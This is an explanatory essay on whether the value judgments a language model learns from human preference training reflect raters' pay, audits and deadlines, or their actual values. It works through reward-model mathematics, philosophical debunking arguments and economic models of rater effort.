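# Whether values learned from human feedback can be explained by rater incentives

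## How raters' choices become a model's value judgments

In preference-based fine-tuning, a language model learns from judgments about which of two or more responses is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make ChatGPT successful. Before this stage, the model has learned to continue text and, usually, to follow instructions. Preference-based fine-tuning then shapes how long, warm and cautious its answers are. It also shapes the model's value judgments, so a chatbot's verdicts, rankings and advice about what is harmful, fair or right depend partly on which responses people preferred during training.

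Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. Somebody pays these raters, sets their pace, writes their instructions and audits their answers. A model's value judgments may therefore simply reproduce the choices that raters were rewarded for making. If so, a chatbot's opinion about euthanasia depends more on how raters' work was checked than on any considerations about euthanasia. How much this explains depends on how the training works, most of which can be shown by following a single comparison.

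### From the rater's screen to a score

In a made-up case, a user writes that her father has advanced dementia and lives on a feeding tube. Her sister wants to stop the feeding, and the user asks whether it would be wrong to agree. A rater compares two replies. Reply A says that agreeing would not be wrong if her father would have refused to go on like this, and explains why. The rater picks Reply B, which is longer, sets out considerations on each side under headings, and recommends the hospital's ethics service, but never says whether agreeing would be wrong.

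A rater may have chosen on a scale. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. Developers have commonly reduced the answer to a binary signal anyway, so a preference for B over A is recorded the same way whether the rater thought for ten minutes or glanced for two seconds. Often no one else looks at the pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors rated replies for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, and that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor because of cost. Those contractors could not see the context in which a reply would appear.

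A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict such choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and a reply. The link between rewards and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form:

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

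The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Say the reward model gives B a score of 2.0 and A a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will choose B 82% of the time. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Our rater chose B, so the loss is 0.20 and the update pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If she had chosen A, the loss would have been 1.70 and the update would have pushed the scores towards each other much more strongly.

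Only the gap between two replies' scores matters. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so no score marks the point at which a reply becomes acceptable, and a high reward means only that a reply is better than the alternatives. The gap also obscures disagreement among raters. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of replies had the same gap and raters chose independently, that rate would correspond to a gap of roughly 1.65, with about 84% of raters choosing the favoured reply. That 84% could come from raters who are all mildly unsure or from a firm majority and a firm minority, and a single score per reply cannot distinguish the two.

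### From the score to the trained model

The developer now trains the language model to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The starting point is the base model. (The term often means a model fresh from reading internet text. Here it means whatever model preference training starts from, which in InstructGPT's case had already learned from demonstrations that raters wrote.) Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem:

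π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Real training approximates this solution.

The formula combines the base model with the reward. Suppose the base model was three times as likely to give the direct reply A as the cautious reply B, and keep the reward gap of 1.5 in B's favour. With β = 1, the reward multiplies B's relative odds by exp(1.5), about 4.5, so the trained model is about 1.5 times as likely to give B as A. With β = 3, the multiplier is only 1.65, so the trained model is still more likely to give A, even though the raters' choices favour B. With β = 0.1, the odds in B's favour are about a million to one, and the base model's initial odds hardly matter. If two replies have equal rewards, training leaves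 the base model's odds between them unchanged, whatever β is.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It solves this formula for the reward, substitutes the result into Bradley–Terry, and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Training still uses both the base model and the raters' choices.

Raters have seen very few of the questions that a model answers. InstructGPT's reward model learned from raters' comparisons of replies to about 33,000 prompts. In the final stage of training, it scored the language model's new replies to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. When a model advises someone about a feeding tube, it may be extrapolating from comparisons about medical disclaimers or tone.

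### Human ratings, AI feedback and written principles

Developers in 2025 and 2026 combine human comparisons with other sources of feedback. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of the values it wants them to have. Claude uses the document to generate training data for later versions, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic still uses human raters too, and its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on several weighted signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's written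 account of intended behaviour. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a reply, have joined pairwise preferences as one of the two dominant forms of supervision where nobody can check answers mechanically.

An AI judge has no wage to protect, so rater incentives directly explain less as models take over ranking from people. Incentives may still have an indirect influence, because the judging model may itself have learned from human comparisons. The written principles involve a different kind of choice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that deciding what "helpful and safe" means is inherently value-laden, and that intelligence alone does not settle the tradeoffs. Outsiders cannot easily determine how much human comparisons influence a given commercial model. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still guard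 their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic work finds that synthetic preferences perform comparably.

### Incentives, tracking and targets

A rater incentive is anything besides merit that makes one answer more rewarding for the rater to choose than another. Pay per task is an incentive because it favours whichever answer takes the least time to reach. The wish to pass an audit or keep the job is another. Contractors' earnings and the grounds for dismissing them vary a good deal.

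An incentive gives the reward model a new leaning only if it leads raters to favour a recognisable kind of reply. In the earlier example, 82% choose B. If raters in a hurry choose at random on 30% of comparisons, B's share falls to 72% and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.96. B still leads, and the model gains no new leaning. If raters instead choose B on that 30% because it is more cautious and an auditor is less likely to fault it, B's share rises to 87% and the gap to about 1.92, so part of the model's caution about end-of-life questions now comes from the audit.

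Some incentives also reward raters for judging well, such as a bonus for matching a careful expert's verdict. Showing that an incentive influenced a judgment therefore doesn't by itself discredit it. A debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief lacks support by pointing to its cause, must also show that the raters' judgments don't depend on the merit of what is being rated.

A judgment tracks a target when a difference in the target would have caused a difference in the judgment. Changing at the same time by coincidence is not enough. For example, raters might come to believe that the daughter deserves a straight answer in the same month that their employer shortens the timer, which leads them to choose the brief reply A to save time. The model's advice would change along with the raters' values, but it would not track them, because the shorter timer caused the change.

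There are at least three things a value judgment might track:

- the raters' considered values, meaning what they would endorse with time and information;
- values that people widely share on reflection;
- what is in fact right, if there are such facts.

InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so a model could follow their considered views faithfully and still depart from what most people think. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

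### The incentive account and its rivals

The incentive account is the claim that rater incentives explain the value judgments a model learns. The strong version is that they explain all of these judgments, and the weak version is that they explain a still unknown share.

The strong form is hard to defend given the formula for the trained model, because rater incentives act on the reward, but the base model contributes its own odds. A defender can reply that developers set β low enough for the reward to outweigh the base model's odds, as in the million-to-one case above. That reply works only where the rewards differ, and only if the reward reflects nothing but rater incentives. The weak form avoids this objection, but any of four other explanations could also have produced the label "B over A".

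The simplest explanation is that the rater's label reflects her own values. She may think a stranger shouldn't tell a family what to do. Ouyang and colleagues accept that their contractors' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may have affected some of the labels.

A rater may also choose a hedged reply over a direct one because the developer's written guidelines told her to prefer replies that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to favor it. Guidelines are easy to confuse with incentives, because a rater may follow them only to pass an audit. But if the guidelines had demanded direct answers, the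 same pay and audits would have led her to choose the direct reply, so the incentive explains why she obeyed the guidelines, not which reply she chose. The two influences are seldom this easy to separate in real data. Ouyang and colleagues list the instructions, the paid job and the source of the instructions together as influences on their labelers' preferences, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional crowd-workers follow their instructions or their innate values.

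A model's value judgments may instead come from the text its base model learned from, in which case the rater's choice may hardly matter. If the base model already answered end-of-life questions with even-handed lists, preference training may have left that habit in place. The same text can also affect the reward, because the reward model starts as a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models favour different values depending on the language model they are built on, even when the preference data and training procedure are identical.

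Finally, the rater may have had no view. She may have picked a response because its headings caught her eye, because the form would not let her record a tie, or because it was her two-hundredth comparison of the day. These are artefacts of attention or interface. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the standard pipeline assumes both that every rater has a preference and that the task captures it. Decades of survey research give reason to doubt both assumptions on value-laden questions, where people often supply non-attitudes, answers with no opinion behind them. The paper allows that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably fine. When raters hurry because they are paid per task, the artefact is partly an effect of incentives, but a bored volunteer with no pay at stake can also be swayed by headings.

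The term "annotator bias" is a poor guide to the incentive question because only some of that bias comes from incentives. Lambert's catalogue of biases in preference data includes a liking for long replies, certain formatting, flattery, and whatever a reply's opening words suggest. Lambert traces several of these to human habits that the labelling criteria never mention, and such habits need not depend on pay. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and judged it still unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on highly subjective values. A study showing that raters favour long replies would support the incentive account only if it also showed that the preference grows or shrinks as pay, deadlines or audits change.

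## When an incentive explanation undermines a value judgment

Suppose a study did show this, and raters' liking for cautious replies about feeding tubes rose and fell with the strictness of the audits. A critic could then argue against the chatbot's caution in three steps:

1. Rater incentives fully explain why the model makes this judgment.
2. Those incentives have nothing to do with the target, so they would have favoured the same judgment whatever the target had been.
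3. Therefore the judgment is no evidence about the target.

This is a debunking argument. Kahane (2011) sets out the general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. A causal premise states where a belief came from, and an epistemic premise states that this source is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth. In the simplest case, a person decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once she learns that the coin determined her belief, she can't justifiably keep believing it on that basis.

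The word "fully" matters in the first premise because every belief has some causes that have no bearing on whether it is true. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have come to believe in relativity if he had been a more gifted musician, which is no objection to relativity. An off-track cause undermines a belief only when none of the belief's other causes track the truth. Kahane also discusses a speculation that a painful skin disease lay behind Karl Marx's views on alienation. If the disease only drew Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, it does not undermine his views.

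When incentives explain only some of the labels, the labels can still be evidence of which reply is better. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a careful rater picks the better of two replies 80% of the time. A label for B is then four times as likely when B is better as when A is. If 30% of raters instead pick B to be safe, whatever its merits, B gets 86% of the choices when it is better and 44% when it is worse. A label for B is now weaker evidence, because it is only about twice as likely when B is better as when A is. A label for A is as informative as before, because only the careful raters give one.

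Pooling the labels can do more damage. Once more than 37.5% of raters pick B to be safe, B wins a majority even when A is better. At 40%, B gets 88% of the choices when it is better and 52% when it is worse. A reward model that fits these choices will rank B first in both cases, so the ranking no longer indicates which reply is better, even though most of the labels came from careful raters. The gap in scores would still differ, at about 2.0 when B is better and 0.08 when it is worse, but a user who sees only the ranking can't see that.

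### Burning cats, Bermuda and moral belief

Philosophers worked out this style of argument for human moral beliefs. Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977) describes someone who rounds a corner, finds a group of young people setting fire to a cat, and immediately sees that it is wrong. It compares this person with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and immediately thinks that a proton went by. To explain the physicist's thought, it is reasonable to assume that a real proton caused the trail. But the onlooker's moral principles seem enough to explain the thought about the cat, whether or not burning it is actually wrong.

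Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American citizen never explain an observation either, but they reduce to facts about individual citizens, which do explain observations. Moral facts might similarly reduce to facts about people's interests and roles, although Harman thought any such reduction would be complex, vague and hard to specify.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied with a test of relevance, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009). If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have obtained even if the assumption had been false. By this test, moral facts seem relevant. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the exterminations. If burning the cat had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitous cruelty, and the onlooker would not have condemned it. Schechter, in *Explanatory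 Challenges in Metaethics*, answers that a moral fact must also make the explanation better than it would be without it. Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania, he argues, explain what Hitler did without mentioning depravity.

Rater incentives threaten a judgment at an earlier point than Harman's challenge does. Harman still explains the onlooker's thought by her moral sensibility, but a rater who is protecting her job may pick Reply B whether or not it strikes her as right. In that case, even her sensibility doesn't explain her choice. Someone who agrees with Harman can therefore still treat labels as evidence of what raters value, unless they also accept the full incentive account. Sturgeon's test is also easier to apply here, because we can ask whether the rater would still have picked B if she had thought it the worse reply, without appealing to moral facts.

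*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) applied the worry to all human values at once. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, such as their own survival and the welfare of their children. Realists about value, who believe in evaluative truths that hold independently of everyone's attitudes, must explain how selection relates to those truths. If there is no relation, values shaped by selection could match the truths only by luck, much as a boat steered by the wind and tides might happen to reach Bermuda.

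Realists can answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about what matters. Street calls this the tracking account and contrasts it with the adaptive link account. Parents who judged that they should care for their offspring tended to care for them and left more descendants, whether or not the judgment was true. The adaptive link account is simpler because it doesn't assume independent truths, and it is clearer about how the advantage arose. It also covers more of the evidence, since it can explain why people are tempted to treat outsiders worse, a tendency many of them reject on reflection, and why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

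Street argues that reflection cannot be relied on to correct people's value judgments if all of them are distorted, because people can only assess some of those judgments in the light of others. A developer who has one model review another's answers faces a similar limit. If the same audits influenced both models, the reviewer may catch inconsistencies and still miss a slant that the two share.

Richard Joyce reached a sceptical conclusion by a similar route in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). According to Kahane, Joyce argues that the evolution of the moral sense can be explained without assuming that any moral belief is true, and that people therefore have no grounds for holding such beliefs. Street finds this scepticism so implausible that she counts it against realism. Joyce accepts it for morality, but thinks people may have practical reasons to keep moral talk as a fiction.

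Street allows that a similar dilemma could arise from any cause of people's values if two conditions hold. The cause's influence must be so extensive that treating it as a distortion would lead to scepticism, and another explanation of that influence must be better than the claim that it tracked the truth. Rater incentives don't automatically meet either condition. The base model's training text and the developer's written principles also influence what a model says, so the influence of incentives may not be extensive enough. An incentive explanation must also account for the ratings better than a serious alternative, which is that raters chose what they thought was better.

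### Whether the two explanations compete

A debate about whether language models have minds helps clarify when one explanation defeats another. Some sceptics argue that a model's training history explains its behaviour so completely that there is no need to attribute beliefs or reasoning to it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) holds that such an argument works only if the debunking explanation is better than the other one and competes with it, so that accepting the first requires rejecting the second. The paper doesn't discuss value judgments or raters' pay, so this section extends its argument to rater incentives.

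It is hard to show that one explanation of a behaviour rules out another. A model's answer may result from matrix multiplication, but human behaviour also has a neurophysiological explanation, and most people don't think this rules out a psychological one. Training on next-word prediction doesn't rule out reasoning either, because completing "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic task. Grzankowski and colleagues do find one case where the explanations compete. If a model reports conscious experiences after training on text full of such reports, the text plausibly explains the model's reports even if the model has no such experiences.

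The rater who picked Reply B might have done so because she needs to pass audits, or because she thinks strangers shouldn't tell a family what to do. Both explanations can be true, since the audits may explain why she read both replies to the end, while her values explain which one she chose. The two explanations compete only if the incentive explanation includes the claim that she would have picked B even if she had thought A was better.

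An incentive can also pass on someone else's values. Suppose a developer concludes, after careful thought, that a chatbot should not judge a family's end-of-life decision, writes this into the guidelines, and pays auditors to enforce them. A rater who disagrees with the guidelines picks the response that follows them anyway to keep her job, so her label reflects the developer's values rather than her own. Similarly, an interpreter may be paid to translate a speech she disagrees with. The second premise of the debunking argument is true if the target is the rater's values and false if it is the developer's.

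Other incentives don't reflect anyone's values. Paying by the task can lead raters to favor replies they can judge quickly, but the company doesn't believe those replies are better. Audits that check each rater against the majority are a less clear case. They give every rater a reason to guess what the others will choose, and if all the raters expect the others to choose cautious replies, they may do the same even if none of them thinks those replies are better. Even when an incentive does reflect a value, it may be the wrong one for the question. If an auditor marks down direct answers because the company fears lawsuits, the resulting labels reflect a concern about liability rather than a considered view about people with dementia.

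An incentive explanation also doesn't exclude other explanations when several causes would each have been enough to produce the same judgment. Most raters think torture is wrong, developers' guidelines presumably agree, and so does most of the text a base model learns from. The audits might have been enough on their own to produce this verdict, but the model would have reached it without them. The incentive argument is most likely to succeed on contested questions, where the base model has no settled answer and raters are divided.

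### Whether the incentive explanation is better

Where the explanations do compete, the incentive account is simpler because it involves only wages, timers and audits, while the rival adds the rater's values. But simplicity decides between them only if they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues complain that debunking explanations of language models are often uninformative. For example, anything a model writes can be attributed to next-word prediction, but that explanation fits every answer after the fact and doesn't help predict what the model will do next.

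A loosely stated incentive account has the same weakness, because it fits whatever the rater chooses and so doesn't explain her choice. If she picks the cautious reply, she was guarding against the auditor, and if she picks the short direct one, she was saving time. The adaptive link account is more informative, because it implies that some values should be common and others almost unknown. An incentive account can also be informative if it names the incentive and the direction of its effect in advance. For example, if raters are guarding against auditors, stricter audits should produce more caution on the kinds of question that auditors check, and little change elsewhere. If raters' own values explain the labels instead, a rater's choices should stay much the same when her employer changes the pay scheme.

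Critics have to compare an incentive explanation with the alternatives separately for each kind of judgment. Audits might be the best explanation for a model's habit of recommending a professional but a poor one for its views on honesty. Showing that audits explain the habit does not make the views on honesty more doubtful, unless the same audits covered both.

### Proofreaders, shared causes and paid experts

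Incentives can reward accuracy. A publisher might pay a proofreader for every real error she finds and deduct money for every false alarm. She marks "recieve" because she is paid to find errors, but also because it is misspelt, and she would have left the correct spelling alone. The first premise may be true in a sense, since she would not have read the page unpaid, but the second is plainly false. Rater incentives also have an advantage over natural selection here, because a developer can try to reward good judgment, whereas nobody designed selection to reward moral insight.

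The proofreader's pay works because a dictionary can settle disputes, but there is no equivalent for the feeding tube. A developer can reward raters for agreeing with a panel of experienced nurses and ethicists, but the labels will then reflect the panel's verdicts and be only as accurate as the panel is. The reply defeats the claim that all paid judgments are worthless, but in moral cases the debunking question then arises about whoever marks the answers.

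A less obvious reply comes from the debate about evolution. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) holds that the hardest task for realists is to explain why people's normative beliefs correlate with independent truths. His answer is a pre-established harmony. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarises the idea, neither the beliefs nor the truths need to cause the other if some third factor is responsible for both. For example, a falling barometer and a storm don't cause each other, but low pressure causes both. In Enoch's explanation, the link is survival. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that helped them survive, and if survival is generally good, those beliefs will tend to be true.

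A rater's label could be evidence of good advice even if the goodness of the advice never caused the label. A company might reward raters for picking replies that serve the person asking, because useful chatbots sell. If serving people's interests is also part of what makes advice good, those interests help explain both the incentive and the right answer. The second premise of the debunking argument therefore has to rule out shared causes as well as tracking.

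Enoch's explanation relies on the value judgment that survival is good, and the commercial version relies on a similar one about serving users. Schechter thinks this is legitimate, even if it can look like cheating, because the challenge is to explain how reliable judgments could have come about, and an explanation may draw on moral beliefs that people already hold. The bigger difficulty is that the harmony extends only as far as the shared cause does. What a customer likes can differ from what is good for her. In the feeding-tube case, the customer is the daughter, but her father has the most at stake and isn't using the product.

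Finally, the argument may discredit too much. Hospitals pay ethicists, so if payment alone undermined a judgment, the ethics service that Reply B recommends would deserve no more trust than the rater's click. Schechter illustrates why irrelevant influences are often harmless. Boredom once led him to surf the internet, where he read an article about the red-spotted newt and formed several beliefs about newts. His boredom had nothing to do with newts, but it led him to evidence about them. He considers several general accounts of when an irrelevant influence undermines a belief, and suspects that no correct principle exists.

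A rough test for paid judgments is whether the pay depends on the answer, which matters more than whether someone is paid at all. A hospital ethicist normally earns the same salary whatever she advises. But if a consultant's next contract depends on telling an insurer what it wants to hear, readers are right to discount her opinion. The incentive argument therefore does discredit some paid experts, and that is not a flaw in it. Raters may resemble the ethicist or the consultant, depending on how their employers check their work. Even when a rater's pay doesn't depend on her answers, a label alone gives others less to evaluate than the ethicist's advice, because the ethicist can explain her reasons and answer objections.

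### Unsupported judgments can still be true

A successful debunking argument removes support for a judgment without showing that it is false. Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. People who learned that their belief came from the pill would have reason to doubt it, even though it is true. Suppose the daughter thought it 60% likely that stopping the feeding would be acceptable, and then a chatbot told her it would be wrong. If audits would have produced that verdict whether or not it was true, she should stay at 60%, because the verdict gives her no reason to move in either direction.

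Rater incentives can also undermine agreement among chatbots as evidence for a value judgment. Kahane discusses Derek Parfit's remark that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. Similarly, if five companies hire raters through contractors with the same auditing rules, their models may agree for that reason alone. In that case, agreement among all five is no stronger evidence for the judgment than one model's answer.

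Debunking can also apply to both sides of a dispute. Kahane observes that Peter Singer casts doubt on some moral views by tracing them to centuries of Christian dominance, although Nietzsche would have traced Singer's own utilitarianism to the same source. A critic who blames chatbots' caution on audits runs a similar risk if she then trusts blunter answers, since paying raters by the task may have encouraged those. She needs to check both the cautious and the blunt answers for the effects of incentives.

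The argument undermines the chatbot's verdict only if the daughter takes it on trust. The chatbot may add that her father said years ago that he would never want to live on a tube, and that a person's wishes about his own body should count. She can weigh those considerations herself, and it makes no difference why the model produced them. Kahane points out that this has a limit, because reasons eventually run out. If she asks why a refusal should still bind now that her father no longer remembers making it, the answer may come down to an intuition. The origin of that intuition then matters a great deal, since there may be nothing else to support it.

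### If there are no independent moral facts

Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments implicitly assume that moral truths are independent of people's attitudes. If there are no such truths, it makes little sense to object that evolution failed to track them. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* therefore concludes only that a moral belief of evolutionary origin is unjustified at least if it aims to track mind-independent moral truths.

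Street uses the same point to argue for antirealism, the view that evaluative truths depend on evaluative attitudes. On one version, what a person has reason to do depends on which of her judgments would survive scrutiny in light of all her others, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If so, evolution supplied the attitudes people start from and did not lead them away from truths independent of their attitudes. People can still make mistakes on this view. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give up that judgment on reflection.

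Antirealism answers the argument from evolution, but in general it doesn't answer the argument from rater incentives. Evolution influenced what people value, whereas an audit can lead a rater to choose a reply that doesn't match her values. If she would endorse Reply A on reflection but picks B to be safe, her label is wrong by her own standards, whether or not there are moral facts. Antirealism even makes the argument from incentives easier to assess, because what people would endorse with more time and information is partly an empirical question.

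Realists have more to establish, because they need labels to follow what raters value and raters' values to follow the moral truth. Better pay and fairer audits can help only with the first condition. Philosophers still disagree about the second. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do would not settle what to do.

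Schechter mentions one intermediate view, that an action's rightness is the property of being something a fully informed community would approve of. Rightness would then depend on people in general but not on any one rater, so it matters who the raters are as well as what their employers reward.

The hardest case for an antirealist is an incentive that changes the rater's own values. After two years of audits that punish direct answers, she may sincerely believe that a chatbot should never give a verdict on a family's decision. Her labels then express her values, even though the audits produced them. By Street's reasoning, this origin alone does not discredit her values, since every value has some cause. The test is whether her belief would survive reflection, including reflection on how she acquired it. If she learned how the audits had changed her views and still stood by them, an antirealist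 would have no further reason to object. A realist could still ask whether the audits had moved her views closer to the truth or further from it.

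## What mathematical models say about separating raters' motives from their values

Whether incentives make a label unreliable as evidence of the rater's values depends on whether she would have chosen differently if she had thought the other reply was better. A developer's records contain only the choice she made. Economists and computer scientists have built models of raters that show when an analyst can infer values from choices, and what assumptions that requires.

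### How pay determines care

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat rating as a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it cannot fully observe. The rater decides what share of comparisons to judge carefully, called η (eta), and flips a coin on the rest. Judging carefully takes effort, and each equal increase in η takes at least as much extra effort as the one before. The company wants a high η but sees only the labels, so it has to tie her pay to checks on a sample of them.

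The company moves first by offering a contract. The rater then chooses the η that leaves her best off, weighing her pay against her effort. The company anticipates this choice when it designs the contract, and it must also offer enough for her to accept the job. If it could see η, it could pay for the level it wanted. Because it can't, it pays based on a noisy signal, and a rater who dislikes risk needs extra pay to make up for the chance of failing checks through bad luck.

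Liu and colleagues consider two ways to check a rater's work. An expert can label some of the same comparisons, or the company can show the rater a comparison twice and see whether she repeats her answer. Either way, her chance of passing a check is (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how much the check reveals about her care. A rater who answers at random passes half the checks on average.

Suppose a careful rater repeats her answer 92% of the time, which makes c equal to 0.84. The company repeats 100 comparisons and pays 10 cents for each consistent answer, and care costs her the equivalent of 3η² dollars. Her expected bonus is 5 + 4.2η dollars, so she does best by judging 70% of comparisons carefully. If the bonus rises to 14 cents, she judges 98% carefully. (These made-up figures leave out her dislike of risk.)

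Expert checks reveal much less about a rater's care when opinion is divided. If 60% of careful raters and 60% of experts would favour the same reply, c is only 0.04, and the 10-cent bonus gets raters to judge carefully on about 3% of comparisons. If most experts favour the reply that most careful raters reject, c is negative, and a careful rater fails more checks than one who chooses at random. Liu and colleagues consider such disagreement unlikely across most comparisons. But on three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to assess care reliably. They point out that a company that could afford so much expert time could hire the experts to do the rating.

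In the paper's model, the form of the contract also affects how much worse off the company is than if it could see η. With a single bonus for passing an overall test, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. With pay that rises steadily with the number of checks passed, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 therefore cuts the shortfall about 14-fold under the single bonus and 100-fold under steadily rising pay.

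In this model, bad incentives make labels noisier without biasing them towards any kind of reply. Real raters who want to save effort may follow a rule instead of choosing at random, and repeated comparisons can fail to catch this. A rater who always picks the longer reply gives the same answer both times, so she passes every check. The careful rater passes 92%, so the company pays the rule-following rater more for less work.

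### Working back from choices to values

Suppose a share η of raters are careful and pick the better reply with probability q, while the rest always pick the longer one. Let q be 0.8 and η be 0.7. When the better reply is shorter, only careful raters choose it, so it wins ηq, or 56%, of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.24 in its favour. The gap changes sign when η falls below 0.625, the same threshold as for raters who pick the cautious reply to be safe.

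When the better reply is also the longer one, the careless raters choose it too, and it wins 86% of the time. The 30-point difference between 86% and 56% is the share of careless raters, 1 − η. An analyst who knows both percentages can therefore calculate that η is 0.7 and q is 0.56/0.7, or 0.8.

Ordinary reward modelling does not make this correction. If a reward model learns from both kinds of pair and scores quality and length separately, it adds 1.03 to the reward gap for being better and 0.79 for being longer. If it had learned only from the careful raters' labels, it would have added 1.39 for quality and nothing for length.

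The calculation seems to require knowing which reply is better, which is usually the point in dispute on value questions. Economists have a way around this. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) study choices that depend on a frame, a seemingly irrelevant feature of how the options are presented. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If making an option the default can only make people more likely to choose it, 25% of customers are following the default. The other 75% would make the same choice under either policy, and 40 of those 75, or 53%, prefer to share their data.

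A developer could do the same with length by padding Reply A for a random half of the raters and Reply B for the other half. No one has to decide beforehand which reply is better. If A wins 56% of the time when it is shorter and 86% when it is longer, then 70% of raters ignore length, and 80% of those prefer A.

The result doesn't directly show what the 30% who followed length prefer. Anywhere from none to all of them might have preferred A if they had read carefully, so the share of all raters who prefer A could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Goldin and Reck suggest narrowing such a range by changing something that affects how carefully people choose but not what they prefer, such as time pressure. Suppose a longer deadline raises the careful share from 70% to 80%, and A's share when it is shorter rises from 56% to 62%. The careful share grew by ten points and A's share by six, so 60% of the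 newly careful raters prefer A.

This method removes only the influence that the experiment varies. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option under both frames prefer it, and they note that this assumption fails if a bias causes the same mistake under both. If a rater picks the cautious reply to satisfy an auditor, regardless of which reply is longer, she would count as preferring caution. To separate her fear of the audit from her values, the developer would have to vary the audit.

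The method also assumes that the frame has no bearing on what people want. Length may not meet this condition, because a careful rater may think that a worried daughter deserves a fuller explanation. Once careful raters may value length, at least three different groups of raters could produce the same 56% and 86%:

| Careful share of raters | Careful raters who pick the better reply when it is shorter | Careful raters who pick the better reply when it is longer |
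|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 56% | 86% |

If 70% of raters are careful, a developer should remove the reward for length, because it comes entirely from carelessness. Removing it would overrule the raters' values if all of them are careful. Collecting more comparisons would make the 56% and the 86% more precise, but it wouldn't show which case is true. The preference for long replies in Lambert's catalogue of biases could come from carelessness or from values, and so could a preference for cautious replies.

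### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that richer data would not remove the need for such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Whatever that behaviour is, it is compatible with every reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores what the person wants and produces the same behaviour regardless.

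If a rater always picks the cautious reply, three explanations fit every choice she makes. She may value caution and choose accordingly. She may have no view and follow a fixed rule, which is roughly what the incentive account claims, with the auditor supplying the rule. Or she may value directness and reliably choose the reply she likes least.

The Bradley–Terry model has an exact counterpart to the last description, absurd as that description sounds. If we change the earlier scores for Replies B and A from 2.0 and 0.5 to −2.0 and −0.5, and assume that raters tend to choose the reply with the lower score, the model still predicts that 82% will choose B. Reversing every score in this way leaves the loss on every comparison unchanged. Developers use the ordinary version because they assume that people mostly choose what they like, which they could not have learned from any amount of preference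 data.

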